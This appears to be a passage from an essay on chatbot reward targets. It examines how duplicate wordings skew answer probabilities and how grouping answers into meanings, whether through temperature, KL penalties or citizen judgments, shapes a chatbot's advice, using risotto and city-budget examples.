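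A developer could also lower the temperature. At β = 0.1, a Boltzmann policy over wordings gives risotto 90 percent, close to the 98 percent it would get if meanings were the options. For someone who wants the most popular answer, the remaining difference may be too small to justify a classifier. But low temperatures don't help when two answers tie or when someone wants the other 40 percent of the public represented, and they amplify any errors that duplicates have already caused in the learned rewards.

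The number of wordings may be evidence of what people find useful. People may have many expressions for leftovers because there are many things to do with them, and a hundred differently worded recommendations probably come from more people than a hundred copies of one sentence. Merging all the wordings would discard this evidence. More direct evidence is better when it is available, though. Developers can count authors instead of wordings, and they can ask people whether frying leftovers and making soup are different suggestions. In the example, nobody cares about the wording, so the count of 20 is not evidence of what people want.

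The most serious objection is that dividing answers into meanings is a value judgment. Suppose someone asks how a city should close its budget gap, and the possible answers are to raise property taxes, raise sales taxes or cut services. If the chatbot gives each meaning equal probability and the three answers count as separate meanings, it recommends higher taxes two thirds of the time. If the two tax increases count as one meaning, it recommends higher taxes half the time. Whoever groups the answers therefore influences the chatbot's political advice, perhaps without intending to.

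Leaving the counts alone also requires this judgment, because it treats every string as a separate meaning and so favors whichever policy English has more ways to describe. Some targets depend much less on where the boundaries between meanings are. If 25 percent of residents prefer property taxes, 20 percent prefer sales taxes and 55 percent prefer cuts, a target that follows people's first choices gives tax increases 45 percent whether the two taxes are grouped together or kept separate. A KL penalty is also less sensitive to the boundaries, but it takes its shares from the base policy instead of the residents.

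### Who should draw the boundaries

For everyday requests, the user is the natural judge of whether two answers are interchangeable. Someone who asks for dinner ideas can say whether two risotto recipes count as two ideas, and a chatbot can often infer this from the request. For contested public questions, neither one user nor the developer has an obvious right to decide for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using research on citizens' assemblies to choose representative people to give feedback. Those people could also judge which answers are interchangeable.

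People won't always agree on which answers mean the same thing. Most might treat mushroom risotto and bacon risotto as the same suggestion, but a vegetarian wouldn't. A majority vote would put the two in one class and let the chatbot choose between them by how well they are worded. It would be safer to separate two answers whenever a sizable group would object to receiving one in place of the other.

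This rule produces many small classes. If the target sets shares by people's first choices, the extra classes mainly make the shares harder to measure. But if it gives every meaning an equal share, or a share based on its reward, each new class takes probability from the others. Developers who choose a target of this second kind should set the level of detail before they see which answers gain from it, and report results for at least one coarser and one finer set of classes. In the budget example with equal shares, those results would show the chatbot's support for higher taxes ranging from one half to two thirds, depending only on how the answers were grouped.
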